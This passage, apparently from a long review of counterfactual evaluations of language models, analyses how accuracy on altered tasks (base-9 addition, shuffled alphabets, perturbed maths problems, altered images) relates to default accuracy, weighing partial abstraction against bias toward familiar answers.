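Even a reliable correlation across models might reflect only their general quality. A model with more training and better data tends to do better at many tasks, including ones that have no method in common. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

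Several studies have looked for a general factor, a single quantity that explains much of the variation in scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found one that explained 66% of the variance, though the similarity of the tests may have inflated this figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

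A general factor can appear in scores even if the models have no general ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that models learn from overlapping text and that newer models are usually better at everything. Either fact could make scores rise together without a shared mechanism. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its own correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

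The factor may also be weaker among more similar models. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. The decline is tentative because the later group is so small.

Correlations across models are therefore weak evidence that a method transfers from one rule to another. Two tests with no rule in common could easily have a correlation of about 0.7, which would be hard to distinguish from 0.97 with only four models.

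### Accuracy on the line

Such correlations can be very regular in image classifiers. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on images like their training data and on images that differed in some way, such as photographs from a new collection or pictures with added fog. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10.2, a new set of photographs collected in a similar way. A straight line between the probits of the accuracies on the two test sets explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2.

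Making a model larger or smaller, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the same line. Neural networks, random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers all followed this line. A nearest-neighbor classifier stores its training images and gives a new image the label of the most similar stored ones. Methods that work very differently can therefore have the same relationship between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy, so we can't tell from the line how a model gets its answers.

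Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how such a line could arise. Two classes of data form clouds of points around opposite centers, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the centers by $\alpha$ and the spread of each cloud by $\gamma$. It also moves the centers in a random direction, but with many dimensions this has little effect on accuracy. If $A$ is accuracy on the original data and $A'$ is accuracy on the shifted data, then

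$$\Phi^{-1}(A') \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A).$$

If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the original data will score about 82% on the shifted data, and one with 60% will score about 57%. The classifier uses the same procedure on both datasets, and its accuracy falls because the shifted data are harder to separate. This reproduces all three regularities, but it does not show that language models work the same way. Changing the base changes the correct answer to 27 + 62, whereas adding fog to a picture of a cat leaves the correct label unchanged.

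The linear relationship also does not always hold. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumors in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar images scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on a larger image collection followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Language models also differ in their training data, so there is no strong reason to expect all of them to follow one line.

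### MATH-Perturb

A test of newer models shows that scores on original and altered problems can be highly correlated even when the original method no longer works. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems, and had PhD students with mathematical training write two variants of each. The simple variant has a new answer but can be solved by the same method. The hard variant is worded almost the same as the original but needs a different, more difficult method.

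These variants are not counterfactual conditions in the sense used so far, because the ordinary rules of mathematics still hold.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models with chain of thought and no tools. Every model scored lower on the hard variants than on the originals. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
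| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 43.7 | 40.1 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9 | 41.9 | 26.5 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Across all 18 models, original scores have a correlation of 0.99 with simple scores and 0.97 (95% interval about 0.91 to 0.99) with hard scores. Results from 18 models are much better evidence of a correlation than results from four. The hard variants are designed so that the method for the original problem doesn't solve them. The correlation between original and hard scores must therefore come from something broader, such as skill in algebra, knowledge of other methods or the general quality of the models, whose original scores range from 13% to 94%.

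Models with similar default accuracy can also differ in counterfactual accuracy, even when the two measures are highly correlated. NuminaMath-7B, a mathematics model, scored slightly higher than Claude 3 Opus on the original problems but 9 points lower on the hard variants.

Much of MetaMath-13B's default accuracy seems to come from memorization. It solved 32.3% of the original problems that came from MATH's training set, but only 5.2% of those from the test set. On the simple variants, which changed details of the problems, its accuracy was between 7% and 8% for both groups.

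Some mistakes on the hard variants suggest that models kept using a familiar method. One original problem asks for the chance that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a chosen order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The correct answer is 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorization, though the small samples make these percentages rough.

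### The reversal in the spatial task

The spatial task is the clearest exception across models. The table gives default accuracy in percent and the average $C$ over the six altered layouts.

| Model | D, no chain of thought | C, no chain of thought | D, chain of thought | C, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79 | 30.3 | 98 | 25.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87 | 26.5 | 82 | 33.7 |
| Claude | 86 | 44.8 | 85 | 41.7 |
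| PaLM-2 | 90 | 70.0 | 84 | 66.0 |

With chain of thought, GPT-4 had the highest default accuracy and the lowest average counterfactual accuracy. Across the four models, the correlation between the two accuracies was −0.55. GPT-4 scored lowest in four of the six altered layouts. In the other two, it was second best when north and south were swapped and scored slightly higher than Claude with a 270-degree rotation.

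The reversal depends on GPT-4 and on the prompt. The other three models had default scores within 3 points of one another, too close to rank them reliably from 100 rooms. Without chain of thought, GPT-4 had the lowest default accuracy and the correlation was 0.65. Both correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only four models.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from different data, making them familiar with different layouts. But this alone cannot explain why GPT-4 moved from last to first in default accuracy when the researchers asked it to think step by step, because its training data stayed the same.

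The effect of that request on GPT-4 varied with the layout. Its accuracy rose by 19 points in the default layout and by 14 when north and south were swapped, but its average accuracy in the other five layouts fell from 25% to 16%. GPT-4 had probably seen the first two layouts most. The default layout, in which vertical coordinates increase downward, is standard in image-processing software. Swapping north and south makes them increase upward, as in most mathematical graphs. Chain of thought may have strengthened GPT-4's tendency to use a familiar layout, which would raise $D$ and lower $C$.

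Image classifiers can depart from the usual line for a similar reason. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relationship stayed curved, even with probits, when the data contained spurious correlations, which are features that predict the answer reliably in some data but not in other data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested models on handwritten digits whose color usually matched their label in training but was less reliable in the test. The usual line did not hold when some training labels were wrong and the models had fitted all of them, but it did hold when the labels were clean or training stopped early.

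Wu and colleagues also mention "inverse scaling", in which larger models do worse. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) found that when a task contradicts the text a model learned from, larger models tend to rely more on that text and get the task wrong. This would fit GPT-4's results if GPT-4 was the largest of the four models, which Wu and colleagues could not check.

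## One procedure that transfers only in part

Under partial abstraction, a model uses the same column method in base 9 as in base 10 but makes more mistakes in some steps, such as carrying at nine, which was probably much rarer in its training data. We can test this explanation with longer sums, which repeat the same steps more times.

### Reliability per column

Suppose a model gets each column right with probability $p$ in base 10 and $q$ in base 9, and that mistakes in different columns are independent. The answer is correct only if every column is correct, so for numbers with $n$ digits

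$$D_n = p^n, \qquad C_n = q^n.$$

If $q$ is less than $p$, this model produces all three regularities: $C$ is lower than $D$, $C$ is above zero, and both fall as the sums get longer.

The reliability per column is the $n$-th root of the accuracy. The table gives it for GPT-4's two-, three- and four-digit sums.

| Base | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
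| 8 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

In base 9, the values stay close to 0.64. A fixed reliability of 0.64 would give accuracies of 41%, 26% and 17%, and GPT-4 scored 38.6%, 32.2% and 14.6%. In base 10, a fixed reliability of 0.96 would give 92%, 88% and 85%, and GPT-4 scored 98.2%, 87.1% and 83.4%.

With these two fixed values, accuracy falls by 7 points in base 10 and by 24 points in base 9 as the sums grow from two digits to four. The column model reproduces the slower fall in base 10 without any stored answers, because a number close to 1 shrinks slowly when it is multiplied by itself. Wu and colleagues instead read the slower fall as a sign of memorization.

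The fit in base 10 is worst for two-digit sums, where GPT-4 made mistakes in about 1% of columns, compared with about 4.5% in longer sums. GPT-4 may have stored the answers to short sums, or it may make mistakes more often in longer calculations.

GPT-4 might instead use base 10 by mistake on some of the base-9 sums and do the rest as accurately as it adds in base 10. Its accuracy should then fall by the same proportion in both bases as the sums get longer. In base 10, its four-digit accuracy was 85% of its two-digit accuracy, so in base 9 it should have fallen from 38.6% to about 33%, but it fell to 14.6%. The three-digit prediction was close, at 34% against an actual 32.2%, so the evidence that errors build up column by column comes mostly from the four-digit sums.

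### Errors at the carry

The column model treats all columns alike, but addition in base 9 differs from addition in base 10 only in columns that carry. Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose base-9 result differs from the base-10 result, so every test item has at least one such column. If they filtered the longer sums in the same way, about 70% of columns carry in two-digit items, 60% in three-digit items and 56% in four-digit items.

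A model that made mistakes only when carrying would therefore seem more reliable per column as the sums got longer. GPT-4's per-column reliability rose between two and three digits in both base 8 and base 9, but fell at four digits.

Let $q_c$ be the chance of getting a carrying column right, and suppose the other columns never go wrong. Of the two-digit items, about 61% have one carrying column and 39% have two, so

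$$0.61\,q_c + 0.39\,q_c^2 = 0.386,$$

which gives a $q_c$ of about 0.48. The same value predicts an accuracy of 31% on three-digit sums, close to GPT-4's 32.2%. For four-digit sums it predicts 25%, and GPT-4 scored only 14.6%. Mistakes at the carry are enough to explain the base-9 scores up to three digits, but something else must go wrong in the longest sums.

### Bases with letters

Neither version of the model fits the results for bases 11 and 16, where GPT-4's reliability per column drops steadily as the numbers get longer. In base 16, GPT-4's two-digit score implies a four-digit accuracy of 55%, but it scored 9.1%.

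Base 11 uses the letter A as the digit for ten, and base 16 uses A to F for ten to fifteen. GPT-4 may have tracked positions less accurately in long strings that mix letters and numerals. If so, its mistakes in different columns would not be independent.

The two-digit sums in base 16 may also have been unusually easy. Programmers write the value of a byte, the basic unit of computer memory, as a two-digit number in base 16, so these numbers are common in text about computing. On four-digit sums, GPT-4 was no more reliable in base 16 than in base 11.

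### What worked examples add

If the model already has a method that works in base 9, help with the unfamiliar step might raise its accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding up to 16 worked sums to the prompt. The table gives GPT-4's percentage accuracy on two-digit sums.

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
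| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

In base 9, the 16 examples raised GPT-4's reliability per column from 0.62 to 0.94. The last eight examples added only 2.6 points, and Wu and colleagues conclude that more examples would probably not close the gap. This is less clear for base 11, where the last eight added 7.3 points.

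GPT-4 must have already had most of the competence it showed in base 8, rather than learning it from the examples in the prompt. One two-digit sum shows how to add only two pairs of digits, and base 8 has 36 different pairs if order is ignored. Yet a single example raised accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. GPT-4 also scored 82.3% in base 8 with no examples when the prompt did not ask for intermediate steps.

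Base 9 is harder to interpret. Sixteen two-digit sums have 32 columns, and there are 45 different pairs of base-9 digits, so the examples in the prompt could show at most 71% of the pairs. GPT-4 got about 94% of columns right, so it must have worked out at least some of the pairs itself rather than copying every result.

But the examples also spelled out the method, including when to carry, and following a method written in the prompt is easier than finding it unaided. The steady improvement in base 9 could mean that GPT-4 was learning the step, or that each example made it more likely to apply a step it could already perform. Comparing worked examples with examples that give only the answers could separate these explanations, but Wu and colleagues report results only for worked examples.

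They also suggest that examples may give a model more room to carry out a computation, as extra time would for a person. If so, the gap that remained in bases 9, 11 and 16 is harder to attribute to a lack of room.

### Common rules and nearby rules

If a model learns each version of a step from practice, it should do better under a changed rule that is common in its training data. It might also do better under a rule close to the default. These predictions conflict for arithmetic addition, because bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10 but bases 8 and 16 are more common.

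How common a base is seems to matter more. On two-digit sums, all four models scored higher in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, except that Claude with chain of thought scored 4.0% in base 11 and 1.4% in base 8. But GPT-4's lead in base 16 over base 9 fell from 35 points on two-digit sums to 1 point on three-digit sums, and on four-digit sums it scored 5.5 points lower in base 16. With 16 worked examples, the two bases were level.

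Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on guitar chords in altered tunings. Drop-D, a common alternative tuning, lowers the lowest string from E to D. Raising the same string to F is a smaller change in pitch but a much rarer tuning. With chain of thought, GPT-4 gave correct fingerings for 25.8% of chords in drop-D and 12.5% with the string at F, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. Both tunings change only that string, so any chord that leaves it out keeps its usual fingering.

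Drop-D was not clearly better than every other tuning, though. With the next string tuned from A up to B, GPT-4 scored 24.2%, only two chords out of 120 fewer than in drop-D.

GPT-4's accuracy tended to fall as the tuning moved further from the standard one. It dropped from 24.2% to 14.2% when the A string went to C instead of B, and to 10.0% when the D string moved up to F as well. On the ukulele, it scored 16.7% with the G string raised to A, 11.1% with it raised to B, and 10.2% with a second string changed too. But lowering the G string by one note, to F, gave the lowest score of all, 2.8%, so distance from the standard tuning can't be the only factor.

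Wu and colleagues also looked for an effect of distance in 1,204 unaltered logic problems. They asked each model whether it considered the premises and conclusion true, false or uncertain. They then used logistic regression, which models the probability of a correct answer, to test whether these beliefs predicted success. If a model relied only on deduction, its beliefs should make no difference.

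Every model did better when it believed more of the premises and worse when more of them seemed false or uncertain to it. The models also did better when the correct answer matched their belief about the conclusion. The effect of the premises could come from a deductive step that is less reliable with strange material, but the effect of the conclusion suggests that the models sometimes based their answers on the conclusion's plausibility and didn't use the premises.

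### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers have argued about whether a single weak step can explain the failures on another task, letter-string analogies. These problems show a change to one string of letters and ask for the same change to another. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people change i j k l to i j k m.

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outperformed the average of 57 university students on most types of these problems. They concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), challenged this conclusion by shuffling the alphabet and by increasing the distance between letters from one place to two. GPT-3 did poorly on both kinds of problem.

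In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic version. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places in the alphabet and wrote 420 problems for each of these conditions and for the normal alphabet. The problems covered six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, replacing the last letter with its successor, or sorting a string into order. Another 40 problems used an invented alphabet of symbols. Every prompt printed the full alphabet, even the normal one.

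Across all the alphabets, including the normal one, people solved 75% of the problems, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, but the models did worse when the letters were reordered and worse still when the alphabet was made of symbols. Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models lack the generality of human analogy-making.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) reply that the models failed at counting. With a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to find each letter's position in the list before it can work out how the string changed. Language models are known to count badly, so they could fail here even if they were good at analogies.

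This amounts to a version of partial abstraction. Let $a$ be the chance of finding the right rule once the positions are known, let $l$ be the chance of getting one position right, and let $m$ be the number of positions needed. Then

$$C = a \, l^m.$$

For the normal alphabet, $l$ is close to 1 because a model has seen the order of the letters so often. Webb and colleagues claim that shuffling the letters lowers $l$ but doesn't change $a$.

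To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that can write and run code. In one problem, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions and found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17. It then shifted f by two places as well and gave the correct answer, k w b t. They did not prompt it to use code or look at positions.

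The published error counts imply that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems when the letters were one place apart and 30 of 60 when they were two places apart. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the 196 people who tried the same kinds of problem. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people.

One group of failures supports the counting explanation in particular. In ten problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a letter two places on. It got nine wrong, each time assuming that the distance was one instead of using code to find it. It used code for the tenth and got it right.

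Webb and colleagues also considered whether GPT-4 could have seen the problems in training, since Hodel and West had already published them. Its accuracy was nearly the same with a new shuffled alphabet. Without code, an older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before that publication, did about as well as the newer one.

However, the two versions of the test differed in more than code. The prompt without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer, while with code GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some or all of the improvement could therefore have come from the intermediate steps, as it did in SET. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have separated the effect of the code from the effect of the reasoning.

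Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks also raise a difficulty for the counting explanation. They gave each model an alphabet and asked which letter comes just after or just before another. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time in every alphabet. Yet it did worse than people on problems that replace the last letter with its successor, even though finding the next letter is the main lookup those problems require. But each problem requires more than one lookup, and the solver has to notice that the change involves the next letter, so a high score on the check doesn't guarantee success on the problems.

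The two sides also measure success differently. Lewis and Mitchell test whether accuracy falls when the alphabet changes, while Webb and colleagues test whether GPT-4 matches people on the changed alphabet. Webb and colleagues don't report how well GPT-4 with code does on the normal alphabet, so their result doesn't show that code closed the gap between $D$ and $C$.

Scoring also matters, because many of these problems have more than one defensible answer. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the rule might be to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet or to swap the second and fourth letters. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code followed a valid alternative rule. Counting those answers as correct would raise its overall accuracy from 58% to 78%. Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of a sample of people's errors followed an alternative rule, compared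 with 22% for GPT-4 without code.

A longer study, Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), made the letter problems harder, for example by reversing the second string or putting extra letters between its members. People's accuracy fell from 75% on the simple problems to 26% on the hardest, and GPT-4's fell from 45% to 20%. On the hardest problems, changing the alphabet didn't lower accuracy much further for people or models, perhaps because it was already so low.

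Lewis and Mitchell also tested digit matrices, which need no alphabet. The solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three grid. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 _, the missing entry is 6. They either moved the blank to a random place or replaced the digits with symbols. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
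| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Both models did better than people on the original problems, but they lost 33 points when the blank moved. GPT-4 probably didn't misread the task, since it found the blank in all nine positions in a comprehension check. Difficulty counting through a shuffled alphabet can't explain this drop. A blank in the last cell may be easier because the model can continue the pattern, as it learned to do in training. When the blank comes earlier, the model has to use entries on both sides of it.

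Replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference. This is good evidence that part of the method transfers, though the symbol problems left out sequences that count up or down, because the symbols have no natural order.

People may be better at such transfer. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) found that children and adults could extend their knowledge of analogies to unfamiliar material, but the language models it tested could not.

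### Testing the stages separately

Scoring each stage of a task separately could show which stage fails. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, did this for 11 datasets, including the addition problems of Wu and colleagues and a set of English sentences with altered word order. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers split each problem into four stages. First, the model had to identify the relevant quantities, such as the condition that would change, the intermediate results and the outcome. Second, it had to say which of these affect which others. Third, it had to identify the change, such as a new number base. Fourth, it had to work out the intermediate results and the outcome under that change. At each stage, they gave the model the correct answers to the earlier stages, so that earlier mistakes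 would not carry over.

The models were good at the second and third stages. They usually recognized what had changed, much as GPT-4 passed most of the comprehension checks in 2023. They were weaker at identifying the quantities and working out the consequences of the change.

For addition, scores at the last stage varied widely between models. Yang and colleagues use the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and extra items in an answer and has a maximum of 100. Under the changed base, GPT-5 scored 87.8 on intermediate results and 82.7 on outcomes. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored lowest, with 59.1 and 52.4. All seven models scored about 5 to 7 points lower on outcomes than on intermediate results, as one would expect if each further step added some errors.

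These results fit partial abstraction, because the models recognized the new rule but became less accurate when they had to apply it. But the results don't show that the last stage causes the gap between $D$ and $C$. To show that, Yang and colleagues would have needed to give the models the same stage under the default rule, with outcomes to work out in base 10. The first stage uses the original problems, and GPT-5 still scored only between 82 and 89 on the quantities in the addition problems, so some of the difficulty must come from the format of the questions, whatever the base.

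## A general procedure pulled toward the familiar answer

Partial abstraction attributes the errors to the calculation itself. Under prior bias, a model's calculation can strongly support 100 as the base-9 answer to 27 + 62, but the model may still answer 89 because that answer is so common in ordinary text that it starts with a higher probability.

### Evidence plus bias

Suppose that a model chooses between two answers, the correct one and a single rival. Let $s$ be the strength of its evidence for the correct answer, and let $b$ be the advantage of the familiar answer. In the default condition the familiar answer is correct, so the bias adds to the evidence. Under a changed rule the familiar answer is the rival, so the bias counts against the evidence. In log-odds,

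$$\ln\frac{D}{1-D} = s + b, \qquad \ln\frac{C}{1-C} = s - b.$$

This is Bayes' rule written in logarithms. The prior odds of the familiar answer are $e^b$, so a bias of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely as its rival before the model takes any evidence into account. With $b = 2$, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Evidence s | s + b | D | s − b | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 | −1 | 0.27 |
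| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.73 |

The formula reproduces all three regularities: $C$ is below $D$, $C$ is well above zero, and the two rise together. As the evidence rises from 1 to 3, $C$ rises by 46 points but $D$ by only 4, because $D$ is already near its ceiling. Models with almost the same default accuracy could therefore differ widely under a changed rule, as the four 2023 models did in base 8.

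The formula can fit any single pair of accuracies, since $s$ is half the sum of the two log-odds and $b$ is half their difference. For GPT-4's two-digit sums in base 10 and base 9, $s$ is 1.8 and $b$ is 2.2. This fit doesn't support the formula, but longer sums can test it. If extra digits weaken the evidence without changing the bias, the odds of a correct answer should fall by the same factor in every base.

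GPT-4's odds of a correct answer did not fall by the same factor in each base. From two digits to four, they fell by a factor of 10.9 in base 10, 3.7 in base 9 and 28.4 in base 16. The formula fits the four-digit sums in base 9 only if $s$ is about −0.1, which would mean that GPT-4 had no evidence for the right answers and got 83.4% of the base-10 sums right through bias alone. That is hard to believe, since most four-digit sums are too rare to have familiar answers.

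The problem may be the simplifying assumption that there are only two possible answers, since a long sum can go wrong in many ways. Still, accuracy alone is little evidence for prior bias in arithmetic.

### Familiar errors and scores below guessing

A more distinctive prediction of prior bias is that a model's wrong answers should mostly be default answers. If the model were making random slips instead, its wrong answers should be scattered.

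Accuracy can also fall below the guessing baseline. With two possible answers, this happens whenever $b > s$. A model that couldn't apply the new rule, but wasn't pulled toward the familiar answer, would do no worse than guessing.

With $k$ possible answers, let every answer start with a score of 0, add $s$ to the correct one and add $b$ to the familiar one. If the model picks each answer with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its score, then

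$$D = \frac{e^{s+b}}{e^{s+b} + k - 1}, \qquad C = \frac{e^s}{e^s + e^b + k - 2}.$$

When $k$ is 2, these are the same as the two equations above. Accuracy falls below $1/k$ when $(k-1)(e^s - 1) < e^b - 1$, so the bias has to exceed the evidence by more when there are more answers to choose from.

In the spatial task, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of rooms rotated by 180 degrees, below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six equally likely arrangements. With $k = 6$, its scores of 98% for the ordinary layout and 9% for the rotated rooms give $s = 1.6$ and $b = 3.9$. The formula then predicts that GPT-4 gave the ordinary layout in 84% of all its answers for the rotated rooms, and in 92% of its wrong ones.

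Wu and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 gave the ordinary layout, but the number of objects it placed correctly means that it did so in at most 50 of the 100 rooms. A rotation of 180 degrees reverses every direction, so a model that kept the ordinary layout would misplace all three objects in a room. GPT-4 placed 36% of the 300 objects correctly, which is 108. The nine fully correct rooms account for 27 of these, and the other 81 were in the 91 rooms that it got wrong. A wrong room can contain at most two correct objects, so at least 41 of the 91 contained a correct object and therefore didn't have the ordinary layout.

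At least 41 of the 91 wrong rooms must therefore have had something in the right place. No more than 50 of them, or 55%, can have been the complete ordinary layout, far fewer than the 92% that the formula predicts. (This assumes that the scoring, which uses relative positions, gives no credit to an object on the wrong side of the room.)

GPT-4 may often have reversed one axis and left the other alone. That would put one or two objects per room in the right place, an average of 1.5. If it did this in 54 rooms and kept the ordinary layout in the other 37, it would have placed 81 objects correctly. The familiar direction may therefore have influenced each axis separately, which the formula for whole answers does not account for.

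The results for rooms where only north and south were swapped fit the simpler account better. A model that ignored this swap would still place one or two objects correctly, again 1.5 on average. In the 29 rooms that GPT-4 got wrong, it placed an average of 1.48 objects correctly. But other mixtures of errors could give the same average.

Wu and colleagues released the models' responses for this task, so someone could settle whether the errors are pulled toward the ordinary layout by comparing each wrong layout with it. If the errors were spread evenly across the five wrong arrangements, about a fifth would match the ordinary layout. If the models are biased toward the ordinary layout, the share should be much larger, especially in the layouts where GPT-4 scored lowest. The count should include layouts with only one axis reversed.

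The drawing task gives more direct evidence, though Wu and colleagues describe it without counting cases. To check that a model had understood the instruction, they asked it to draw a line at the top of the picture along with the object, and then to flip or rotate both. In some of GPT-4's pictures, the line moved as instructed but the house or penguin stayed upright.

In other drawings, GPT-4 turned the object correctly but drew it more crudely, and its rotated cakes and unicorns were hard to recognize. GPT-3.5 also wrote many more programs with syntax errors, and its share of valid programs fell from 99% for upright objects to between 62% and 75% for objects in other orientations. An invalid program isn't a familiar answer, so these failures look more like a less reliable procedure than a pull toward the familiar.

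A score below guessing also doesn't prove that familiar answers are responsible. In the logic task, which has three possible answers, Claude scored 16.0% on the counterfactual premises without chain of thought, about half what guessing would give. But it scored only 27.2% on the ordinary premises, where a bias toward common-sense answers should have helped. Claude may have favored one of the three answers regardless of the premises.

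### Believable conclusions

Logic problems are useful for detecting bias because a solver's beliefs can favor an answer without being relevant to it. In the regression on 1,204 logic problems, models did better when the correct answer agreed with their own belief about the conclusion. Under the evidence-plus-bias formula, the log-odds of success should be $s + b$ when belief and correct answer agree and $s - b$ when they don't. Logistic regression works in log-odds, so the coefficient for agreement estimates the difference, $2b$.

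Wu and colleagues plot the coefficients with 95% intervals, which they obtained by refitting the regression to 1,000 random resamples of the data. Agreement with belief had a positive coefficient for all four models.

The harm done by strange premises fits a lower $s$ better than a bias, so both explanations may apply to the same problems.

People show a similar bias. Many accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow from the premises. Psychologists call this a content effect. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) used three kinds of problem to look for it in both language models and people.

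The first was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another. The second was judging whether syllogisms like the one about roses are valid. The third was the Wason selection task, in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule of the form "if one side shows this, the other side shows that". In all three, models and people were more accurate when the content of the problem supported the logically correct answer.

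This makes the gap between $D$ and $C$ weaker evidence that a model lacks a general method, because people who can reason logically also reason less accurately about unlikely content. But a content effect isn't always a bias toward one answer. In the Wason task, for example, a familiar rule may make it easier to see which cards matter, and that would raise $s$.

### Familiar objects with one thing changed

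Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, counted how often errors were default answers in vision language models, which take pictures as well as text. They altered pictures of well-known things and asked simple questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

They tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On unaltered pictures, every model named the objects and gave the usual counts with 100% accuracy. The table shows their average accuracy, in percent, on the altered pictures.

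| Picture | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | a changed element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1 |
| National flags | one star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 |
| Chess pieces | one piece removed or replaced | 26.3 |
| Game boards | one row or column added or removed | 2.3 |
| Invented grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 |

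A seventh task used optical illusions. Across all seven tasks, accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of answers were the familiar number or the familiar answer to the illusion. Roughly nine in ten errors were therefore familiar answers, as expected from prior bias.

No model can have seen the invented grids in training. For these grids, the familiar answer is the number that would continue the pattern of the surrounding cells. That number made up 56% of the errors, so a pattern in the picture can also pull a model toward a wrong answer, though apparently less strongly than a well-known fact does.

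The illusions fit the two-answer formula most closely. In the original Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. The altered version keeps the surrounding circles but makes the two circles unequal, so the correct answer is reversed. The models were right on about 24% of the altered illusions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Their overall average of 50.87% implies about 78% on the originals.

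The models gave the textbook answer to 78% of the original illusions and 76% of the altered ones. The formula gives a bias of about 1.2 and evidence of only 0.05, so what the picture showed had almost no effect on the answer.

This example also shows that a high $D$ can mean little. A model can report that a normal dog has four legs without counting them, so the perfect scores on unaltered pictures may not involve any counting.

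Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" All five models were always right about the original pictures but averaged only 25% on the altered ones. The correct answer was always "yes" for an original and "no" for an altered picture, so a general tendency to say "yes" would produce the same result, though it couldn't explain the errors on the counting questions.

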